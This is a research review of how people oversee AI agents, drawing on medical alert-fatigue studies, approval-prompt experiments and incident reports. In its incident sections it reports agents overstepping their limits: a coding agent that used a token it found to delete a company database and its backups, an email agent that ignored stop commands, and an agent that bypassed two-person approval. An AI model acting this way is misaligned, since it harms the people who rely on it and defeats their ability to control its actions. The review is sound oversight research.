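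Some clinicians said that their eyes passed over alerts that had become "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert by its colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. Many of them thought this worked well and did not find it tiring. They were most exhausted by alerts that they had to read closely and struggled to understand, and some eventually began dismissing those quickly too.

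A fast click can therefore mean that the doctor didn't notice the alert, correctly judged it irrelevant, or found it difficult and gave up. Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians about their experience as well as measure their clicks. Interviews would still miss some failures, because clinicians can't report alerts they never noticed.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue more strictly, as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as workload. This would distinguish fatigue from the effect of a badly worded alert, to which doctors would respond poorly even on the first day. The proposal is untested, and although it would detect a decline, it would not show at which stage responses were failing. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which would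 meet part of this definition.

### Habituation or good judgement?

Clinicians may override so many alerts because of habituation, paying less attention to any message that keeps appearing, whatever it contains. They may instead have learned that most alerts are irrelevant and sensibly spend little time on them.

Much of the evidence favours the second explanation. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* reviews the records behind 382 alerts and finds that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. But even alerts that software classes as very severe can be mostly unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode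 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them.

Harm after an override also seems uncommon. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, an adverse event followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies judged whether the events were preventable, and their rates of preventable events were 0.8% and zero.

These figures show that most overrides are correct, but it doesn't follow that doctors should override alerts without reading them. If 7.3% of alerts are relevant, a doctor has to read about 14 to find one that matters. At 8 seconds each, this takes just under two minutes. Preventing a serious bleed is worth two minutes of reading, but preventing mild drowsiness isn't, so whether doctors should read the alerts depends on how severe the harm is as well as how many alerts are relevant.

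We would expect doctors using good judgement to override irrelevant alerts and heed most of the important ones, whereas habituated doctors would override both at similar rates. Ray and colleagues likewise suggest that similar override rates for every type of alert would be a sign of fatigue.

Doctors do distinguish between serious and minor alerts to some extent. In one early study, they overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 93% of minor interaction alerts. Van der Sijs, Mulder, van Gelder and colleagues found that doctors on the wards of a Dutch hospital cancelled the order after 20% of duplicate alerts, 11% of overdose alerts and 2% of interaction alerts. Part of that difference is justified, because doctors can often manage an interaction by monitoring the patient instead of cancelling the order.

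A study of dosing alerts for patients with kidney disease, included in van der Sijs's review, found that doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts but 48% of the correct ones. Between 36% and 39% of the alerts were false, so doctors must have overridden practically all the false ones to reach 68% overall. They could tell correct alerts from false ones very well, yet they still overrode almost half of the correct ones.

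Ray and colleagues read the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues as evidence against simple fatigue, because override rates differed between types of alert. Clinicians did accept most duplicate-drug alerts. But they overrode alerts about allergies, age and kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% to 79%), although the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 12% to 92%. They may have stopped distinguishing between these three types, which would suggest fatigue, or they may have read the kidney alerts and underestimated the danger.

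Changes over time are equally ambiguous. In one hospital, override rates for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. Habituation could explain this rise, but so could doctors gradually learning that the alerts were unreliable, or software producing more irrelevant alerts each year. One of the Australian doctors described becoming careful again after a mistake, then less careful once nothing had gone wrong for a long time. This could reflect fading attention or a reasonable change in expectations.

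The experiment with students varied the frequency and relevance of alerts independently to separate the two causes. Only frequency affected how long the students spent on an alert, which favours habituation. But the students received no feedback and had little medical knowledge, so they may have been unable to tell that one group's alerts were more relevant than another's, and therefore unable to respond to the difference.

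The captopril errors suggest that good judgement about a type of alert can cause failures. The doctors had correctly learned from experience that this alert was nearly always irrelevant. When it mattered, many of them knew what the interaction was but followed the rule they had learned and took the wrong action. A developer who has correctly approved a hundred clean-up commands could make the same mistake with one that deletes the only backup, even after reading it.

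Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving two groups of experienced doctors the same number of alerts, mostly correct for one group and mostly false for the other, with feedback after each response. They could then show both groups an alert about the same rare, dangerous order and ask the doctors, right after they click, what the alert said. If habituation is the cause, both groups should miss the danger about equally often and remember little of the message. If doctors are instead adjusting to unreliable alerts, the group that had mostly correct alerts should catch it more often. Doctors in the other group who override the alert but can repeat its message accurately have read it and discounted it, as most of the doctors in the captopril case seem to have done.

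## Which changes help reviewers notice and understand problems?

The changes that have done best in tests give reviewers evidence they lacked or tell them what kind of problem to look for. Sending reviewers fewer prompts saves them effort, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at catching harmful actions. AI explanations help reviewers when the AI is right and tend to mislead them when it is wrong.

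### Asking less often

An agent that asks for approval less often leaves the reviewer more time for each prompt. The hard part is dropping the prompts about safe actions while keeping those about dangerous ones. The usual "Always Allow" button does this poorly because it often covers a whole tool. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search one project folder may also be letting the agent search the rest of the disk.

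Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within set bounds. It sits between the agent and its outside tools, and describes each request to a tool by four properties:

*φ* = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, *τ*, *E*⟩

Here *l*ᵢ is where the input comes from, *l*ₒ is where the output goes, *τ* is how sensitive the data is, and *E* is what the request does, such as reading or deleting. ConLeash checks whether the user has already approved a bound *φ*′ that is at least as broad in all four respects, written *φ* ⊑ *φ*′. If so, the request goes through; otherwise, the user gets a prompt offering several scopes, such as one file or a whole folder. A user who approves searches of a sales folder gets no prompts about later searches there, but does get one if the agent tries to search the home directory. Users can also write bans in ordinary language,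 and no later approval can override them.

The researchers replayed 50 sessions recorded from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 requests, 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash flagged 278 of these (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode flagged six, and a tool-wide "Always Allow" flagged none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a bound to decide which requests went too far, whereas auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Some of the 291 requests may have been harmless, for example if a developer had moved on to a second project.

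Sixteen people then tried ConLeash. Each did three short tasks with it and three with the ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. The agent overreached in four of the six tasks. In one, it fixed a login bug as requested and then read a secret key. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, and ConLeash let 41.9% of requests through without prompting the user. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash. But Li and colleagues don't report how often people refused the overreach with either interface, so the study is evidence that ConLeash reduces interruptions, but not that it improves oversight. A language model also takes 4.69 seconds to classify each request, though storing earlier classifications could remove most of that delay.

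Showing reviewers fewer prompts could also help by making harmful requests a larger share of those they see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a system lets through 41.9% of the safe requests, and none of the harmful ones, without a prompt. The harmful share of the remaining prompts rises from 2% to only 3.4%. To raise it to 29%, the system would have to let through 95% of the safe requests.

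The approval experiments are not encouraging either. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people blocked less overreach. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen enough prompts to tire them. A system that removed every unnecessary prompt would still depend on how well people read and judge the rest.

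### Redesigning alerts, or sending them to someone else

Hospitals have long been cutting and redesigning alerts. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on prescribing alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the doctor changed the prescription. They didn't count a doctor's stated intention to monitor the patient, because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

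Twenty-two of the studies searched patients' records for changes to the prescription. On average, doctors accepted 39% of pop-up alerts and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used fax or post, and one waited for the doctor to ask for a check. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance, while severity levels, shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding an alert did not appear to.

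Pharmacists can discard irrelevant alerts before they reach a doctor, which would raise the acceptance rate even if doctors judged each alert as before. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that doctors take advice more readily from a polite colleague than from an on-screen warning. The alerts may have differed too, since the pharmacists handled areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with weak kidneys. Similarly, when an AI agent asks to delete a database, a company could send the request to the person who maintains it, who is more likely to understand the consequences than whoever is running the agent.

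*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* covers 60 articles published up to October 2021. It lists 33 factors with a consistent effect on acceptance, but only nine of the studies tested a deliberate change. The table gives some of the main results.

| Change or difference | Type of study | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher severity level | Comparison of 50,788 existing alerts | Odds 1.74 times higher |
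| More visible display | The same comparison | Odds 4.75 times higher |
| New severity levels, display and tailoring together | Before and after, 3,717 alerts | Rate 4 times higher when prescribing |
| Some alerts switched off for pharmacists | Before and after | Rose from 4.9% to 15.6% |
| Mid-level interaction alerts suppressed | Before and after | Rose from 2.1% to 3.9% |

If doctors accept 20% of alerts to begin with, odds 1.74 times as high would mean an acceptance rate of about 30%, and odds 4.75 times as high would mean about 54%. But both figures come from comparing alerts that already differed, and doctors may accept severe alerts more often because those alerts are more often right. The fourfold rise followed several changes at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

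Acceptance rates can also rise while doctors act on fewer warnings. After the hospital suppressed mid-level interaction alerts, the number of alerts apparently fell from 19,217 to 4,461. On those figures, doctors accepted about 400 alerts before the change and about 170 after it. The change nearly doubled the acceptance rate, but if the two periods were equally long, it also kept doctors from seeing more than half of the warnings they would have acted on.

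The reviews seem to disagree about interruptions. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a hospital study in which doctors accepted alerts more often when the alerts interrupted them, whereas interrupting pop-ups had the lowest acceptance in the review by Hussain and colleagues. But most of the alternatives in that review replaced the pop-up with a pharmacist, which is very different from showing the same message without interrupting. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that non-interrupting alerts did well in every study it covered, but that only interrupting alerts have support from randomised trials. A notice in the corner of the screen is therefore a poorly tested substitute for a prompt when an agent's action is irreversible.

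Adding relevant information to an alert does not always make it more persuasive. In one randomised trial of drug interaction alerts, doctors were less likely to accept alerts that displayed a potassium level associated with a dangerous excess. Perhaps they already knew about the problem and had a plan for it.

### Keeping a familiar message noticeable

Designers can also try to slow habituation. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of warnings for people using ChatGPT or Claude, recommends focusing warnings on serious concerns, limiting repetition and letting users control how often they appear. It also calls for longer trials, because people may stop noticing the warnings once the novelty wears off.

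Another approach is to vary a warning's appearance so that people can't dismiss it just because it looks familiar. In a three-week field experiment with Android users, published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people heeded changing warnings more than ones that always looked the same. But a familiar appearance can also be useful. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they recognised alerts by colour or layout. If every approval prompt looked different, reviewers couldn't use this shortcut to recognise the harmless ones. Varying only the prompts for dangerous actions would preserve the shortcut, provided the software could identify those actions.

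Planting known errors in an agent's output can keep reviewers alert even when real errors are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes this and suggests treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. The paper does not test the proposal, and it warns that employers could use such monitoring to judge employees' performance. The nearest evidence is the visual search experiment by Becker and colleagues, which suggests that a company would have to keep varying the planted errors. Reviewers would also spend time dealing with them.

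### Stating what an action will do

A reviewer who reads a prompt carefully may still not work out what the action will do. Hossain and colleagues tested a display that states the combined effect in a sentence just above the buttons. The twenty reviewers who used it saw the same facts as the group with the log of earlier steps, but arranged differently. In the invoice example, the sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It didn't state that this broke the user's rule. Reviewers could open the log entries that supported the sentence.

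| | Log of earlier steps | Effect stated in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Safe requests approved | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions correct | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Stating the effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between tasks. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the change may have made no difference. Reviewers' sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 1.6 to 1.8 and their criterion (*c*) fell from about 0.35 to 0.19, which suggests that they understood slightly more and also objected more readily. Reviewers benefited much more from having the information at all, instead of a short description.

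Stating the effect did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the display stated the effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short, and that a diagram of where the file's contents came from might work better.

The sentences in this experiment were always correct. In real use, software has to work out the effect, and when the researchers tested theirs separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89%). If reviewers stopped 76% of the violations it detected and none of the others, they would stop about 68% overall. The software also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. For violations that depended on earlier steps, detection fell from 86% to 64% when parts of the record were missing. A confident but wrong sentence could do more harm than a long log, and the researchers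 say the next study should examine incorrect summaries.

### Lists of what to check

People who review finished work often need help deciding what to check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most programmers who missed silent defects had never run a test that could reveal them. A list of requirements that no test had covered would show reviewers where to look.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing this idea when they showed a specification to people reviewing a web agent's answers. People did better with it than with the other summaries, but took longer. The team's later interface, which built on the specification, used the agent's own reasoning to mark requirements as met, so it could repeat the agent's false claims. A list based on which tests had actually run would avoid this weakness, though it could still omit requirements that nobody had written down.

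There is less evidence for checklists, which name problems to look for in any piece of work. In the code review experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, a checklist did not reliably improve on a simple instruction to focus on security, which also takes less effort. With either one, reviewers still need the relevant knowledge. A question such as "Does the code protect passwords with an outdated method?" helps only a reviewer who knows which methods are outdated.

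### Explanations against plain evidence

AI can help a reviewer by finding relevant evidence, or also explain what the evidence means. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Participants recruited online checked whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They could all search the web, and some also had an AI fact-checker that searched for sources, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

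The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly on its own, compared with 75.1% for the average participant. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. A company would most want people to check the cases where that confidence is low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, a majority vote of the participants was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

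Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged the low-confidence sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the unaided group (73.3% correct versus 69.3%).

When the AI was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict got up to 86% of sentences right, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence and 71.3% for those without help. But when the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group, which cancelled the benefit. In those cases, people who saw only the evidence were about as accurate (64.0%) as the unaided group (61.5%). Showing another group the AI's arguments for both answers prevented over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy even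 when one side had the right answer.

These results suggest that the AI was more useful for finding evidence than for interpreting it. A quotation from a website can support or contradict the AI's verdict, so it gives the reviewer independent evidence to judge. In an explanation, the AI has already selected and connected the facts to support one conclusion. If an AI were nearly always right, explanations might give the highest overall accuracy, but the reviewer would be there mainly to catch its errors.

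Other experiments found broadly similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's answers than a source document alone did. Retrieved passages made them rely on the answers so much less that they tended to reject correct ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

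Evidence helps reviewers only if they use it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (*r* = −0.29). The correlation is modest, but it means the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also somewhat less likely to read the material that could correct them. For them, noticing the problem remains the weak stage even when they have a link to good evidence.

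The benefit of evidence also shrank with practice. In a later round, unaided participants judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adapting the assistance as reviewers become more skilled.

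### Making people think before they answer

Some interfaces use what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which make people reason before they can accept an AI's suggestion. An approval prompt could require the reviewer to name the folders that a command will delete before the "Allow" button appears, or to write down a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Deciding first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

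*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an influential 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues used cognitive forcing functions to reduce people's over-reliance on AI advice. People also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that relied on users' preferences could therefore choose the design that reduced over-reliance least.

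The technique can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and links them to alert fatigue among doctors. One possible reason is that people start clicking through a question when they see it at every prompt. At 20 seconds per answer, a developer with 50 prompts would spend about 17 minutes answering, mostly about harmless commands. Asking only before irreversible actions would take less time and make people less likely to form a habit of answering without thinking.

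Forced reflection relies on what the reviewer already knows. A question such as "What could go wrong here?" would probably have the same limit as the security warning that Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave programmers. That warning helped much less with the unchecked number than with SQL injection. Reviewers who had not thought of entering a negative number would answer the question honestly and still approve the code.

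### Hard stops

Some clinical alerts block an order instead of relying on the doctor's judgement. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls these hard stops. They either prevent the order entirely or hold it until the doctor takes a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist, whereas a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement.

Hard stops change what doctors do. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. Hussain and colleagues also mention hard stops that kept patients from potentially life-saving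 treatment. They left such alerts out of their comparison because doctors who can't easily refuse an alert may comply without agreeing with it.

The chain formula shows why a hard stop can work without being understood. If nobody can get past the hard stop, only availability still matters, and the formula shrinks to

*C* = *a*

Every order that triggers the alert stops, including safe ones, whether or not the doctor reads or understands the message. If only 7.3% of alerts are relevant, as in one of the studies of prescribing alerts, making them all hard stops would block about 13 safe orders for every dangerous one. A doctor who correctly saw that the alert was irrelevant could only look for someone to lift the block.

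A blocked doctor may also learn nothing about the danger. In the trial by Strom and colleagues, doctors reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of the near-hard stops, so evidently many were not persuaded. Some may have had good reasons, and others may just have wanted to finish the order. Requiring a call to a pharmacist improves the decision only if the pharmacist understands the case, and then the pharmacist's interpretation has replaced the doctor's.

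Researchers who systematically reviewed studies of hard stops consider them powerful tools but want hospitals to involve users in the design and check carefully for harm, TechTarget reports. In one of those studies, users accepted hard stops well, probably because they rarely met one. Hard stops for AI agents could also be kept rare by limiting them to clear-cut and irreversible harm, such as deleting the last copy of a backup.

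### Are agents' interfaces built around the agent?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that many of these failures arise because developers build interfaces around the agent's own processing. The screen shows plans, reasoning and tool use in the form and order the agent produces them. The person has to extract what matters while pursuing a task, granting permissions and foreseeing consequences. People under this load fall back on quick habits, such as approving whatever reads fluently.

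The paper also argues that people lose the skills they need for oversight as agents do more of the work. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about factory automation. An operator who seldom does the job gets little practice for the rare occasion when the machine fails. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce the kind of output that tired people approve. The paper recommends designing for the reviewer's attention and skills, with well-chosen interruptions, planted errors, breaks, and regular practice without AI.

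Several results support the first part of this argument. People judged facts better when they were shown independent quotations than when they were shown the AI's reasoning. The web-agent interface that organised the agent's own claims more neatly made people more confident but not more accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, arranging a log around the question the reviewer had to answer may have reduced unsafe approvals.

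The prompts in Yan's experiment already described each action in plain language, but people still allowed much of the overreach. Even when a display designed around the reviewer makes an action's consequences clear, the reviewer still has to decide whether the user's request covers them.

The evidence on declining skill is also mixed. Anthropic's testers let dangerous commands through more often late in a session, but the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind became more accurate between rounds. The fact-checkers made the judgments themselves each time, which is the kind of practice the paper recommends. Someone who hands a whole job to an agent gets much less practice, so the fact-checkers' improvement does not rule out a decline among people who mostly delegate.

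### Repairing one stage exposes the next

Prescribing alerts illustrate how much fixing a single stage can help. Doctors on ward rounds read only 17% of their alerts. In the simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors noticed nearly all the alerts that called for a changed order, but responded correctly to only 62% of those they noticed. If both figures applied to the same doctors, they would respond correctly to about 11% of such alerts. Getting them to read every alert would raise this to 62%, and making the alerts more noticeable after that would not help. Clearer wording alone would raise it to at most 17%, because doctors would still leave the other 83% of alerts unread.

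The order in which an organisation tests its remedies can therefore affect which ones seem to work. In the experiment with silent defects, perfect interpretation alone would have raised the catch rate from 39% to 46%. If the programmers had already been running the right checks, perfect interpretation would have raised the rate from 76% to 88%, a gain almost twice as large. The remaining 12% would be defects that people recognised but failed to repair. A team that tried better explanations first might drop them because the gain looked small, although they would have helped more once reviewers knew where to look.

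## What keeps people who see a problem from stopping the agent, and what helps?

A reviewer who has noticed and understood a harmful action may still fail to stop it. The reviewer may lack the time, authority or skill to act, or may hesitate because stopping the agent has drawbacks. The stop control may also not work. The most promising remedies limit what the agent can do or make its actions reversible, neither of which requires anyone to react faster.

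### Failures in 695 reported incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 types. In 453 incidents, a person was involved in everything the AI system did. In the other 242, the system took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. The table gives the six types that bear most on noticing and stopping a problem.

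| Type of failure | Person involved at each step | System took the lead | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
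| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Users could not tell what the system was doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |

One incident can count under several types. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the number of incidents in each, because the databases contain only failures that became public. As with other incident reports, the counts can't be used to calculate pass rates. Many of the incidents in the first column also involved chatbots or voice assistants. In one, a man who was away from home couldn't stop his Amazon Alexa from playing loud music at 2 a.m., and the police had to enter his flat and unplug it.

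Lack of time differs most between the columns. Wang and colleagues note that this fits their explanation that a more autonomous agent completes more work between moments of human involvement. But most of the incidents in the second column are recent, so newer products or changes in what journalists report could also contribute to the difference.

### Too little time

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too. The deletion took about nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that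 Railway had not asked for confirmation and that his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours.

A reviewer can stop an action only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(effect) − *t*(visible)

The left side is the time the reviewer needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and operate the control. The right side is the time between the first visible sign of the problem and the harm. In Yan's experiment, people took just under eight seconds to answer a prompt that described one action in plain language. Somebody watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds at most to read a technical command and stop it, with no prompt to hold the command until they answered. If nobody was watching, oversight failed first at perception, but a watcher would probably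 have been too late anyway.

Harm is sometimes less sudden, because an agent can make a mistake long before acting on it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs and records when each error began, when an observer could have recognised it, and whether the agent recovered by itself. A reviewer can step in once an error is recognisable, but interrupting an agent that was about to correct itself wastes time.

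A better display can give people more time to stop an agent by revealing its next move earlier. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) timed 33 people as they told a robot to stop when it made a mistake. The design of the robot's eye display affected how quickly people stopped it, but which step went wrong had a far larger effect.

### A stop command that doesn't stop the agent

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had more time but could not stop her agent from her phone. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had an agent built on the OpenClaw software suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but began deleting emails after she connected it to her much larger main inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands, but it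 carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the program.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "compaction", when the software shortens a long history to make room. Both TechBriefly and Wang and colleagues report that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the database entry describes an attempt to delete them.

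Yue had noticed the problem, understood it and wanted to stop it, so the failure came at the intervention stage. Her stop commands went through the same channel as her other instructions, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a ban typed into a prompt against everything else it has been told. The Replit agent that erased a database had also been told to make no changes. Ending the program worked for Yue because it did not depend on the agent following an instruction.

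*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, reports that users of five can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Another five have a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live. Six can start work when an event such as a new email triggers them, and run without human involvement.

A control may also do less than its label suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five commercial agents as they worked in May and June 2026. With Claude's permission setting on "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user. In one test, the reviewer let the agent create an email draft. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked.

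### No authority or no skill

The person who could stop an action may never get the chance to review it. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed that check. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A second reviewer might have refused the change.

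People outside the organisation have even less control. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent and no way to stop it.

Others have access to the agent but feel that the decision is someone else's. In the prescribing simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, some doctors left a dose unchanged because a specialist had chosen it. A lack of skill can also be an obstacle. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers recognised four silent defects but failed to repair them.

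### When stopping costs something

Stopping an agent delays the task and may waste the work it has done. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the share of that loss that stopping would prevent, and *k* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and stopping it would prevent 80% of the loss but cost $200 in delay. The expected saving is $800, which exceeds the cost of the delay, so the company should want its reviewer to stop the agent. But if the reviewer bears the whole cost of the delay, say by missing a deadline, and only a tenth of the loss, their expected saving is $80, which is less than the $200 cost. A reviewer who considered only their own costs would let the action go ahead. Wang and colleagues find that the person who delegates a task, the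 person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different, so this mismatch may be common.

Crude controls make stopping an agent more disruptive. Many of the interfaces in the incidents let people hand over a task or shut down the whole system, with few options in between. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the feature for everyone. A reviewer who can pause an agent, or block one action while harmless work continues, has less to lose from a false alarm.

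There is little direct evidence of how much the drawbacks of stopping an agent deter the people overseeing it. The closest evidence comes from the students who handled prescribing alerts. They were reluctant to cancel orders when doing so left their task list incomplete, though they may also have been unsure whether the orders were dangerous.

### When people step in on an agent they are watching

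People readily stopped an agent in an experiment where doing so had no downside for them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people do eight web tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each website had one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Viewers could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to object.

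Viewers usually objected at the first unexpected behaviour, such as when the agent didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they mostly accepted its choices. They nearly always checked an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising. But their published percentages show an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four where everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and a decline in two.

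Operator itself was partly responsible for this result. When tested without supervision, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. In those five, which depended most on the person's judgement, people avoided the manipulation an average of 54% of the time when supervising Operator and 33% when working alone.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from noticing more. In 66% of cases, supervisors said they had seen no manipulation, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Supervisors often abandoned a task because the agent had surprised them, and so avoided manipulation they had not identified. In signal detection terms, they may have become more willing to object without getting better at telling honest pages from manipulative ones. The experiment can't settle this because every website was manipulative, so false alarms couldn't be measured.

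Watching the agent also took a lot of attention. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, and two looked only at the tab it had opened. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Someone busy working out what the agent is doing has less attention left to judge whether the website can be trusted.

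Outside the laboratory, people seem to intervene for more practical reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users corrected mistakes, got agents out of loops and added preferences they had left out, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some took over before anything had gone wrong to prevent an irreversible mistake, particularly if earlier errors had already forced them to repeat the task.

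### How often users interrupt

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it for about ten sessions, according to Anthropic's analysis, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Experienced users also let more sessions run without approving individual actions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

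The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the same rise small, and it amounts to only four more interruptions per 100 turns. The rise doesn't necessarily reflect closer supervision. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes, and people who dislike the agent may stop using it before they gain experience. None of these figures show how many harmful actions users saw or stopped.

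In an independent collection of sessions, most objections came after the agent had finished its turn. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it, but pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Objecting afterward works for a draft or a piece of code, which the agent can rewrite, but it is too late if the agent has deleted a database.

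### Does stepping in repair the problem?

An agent might have recovered without human intervention, so counting interventions doesn't show whether they helped. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) solves this by replaying the run. Its agents handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop, which software can restore exactly to any earlier moment.

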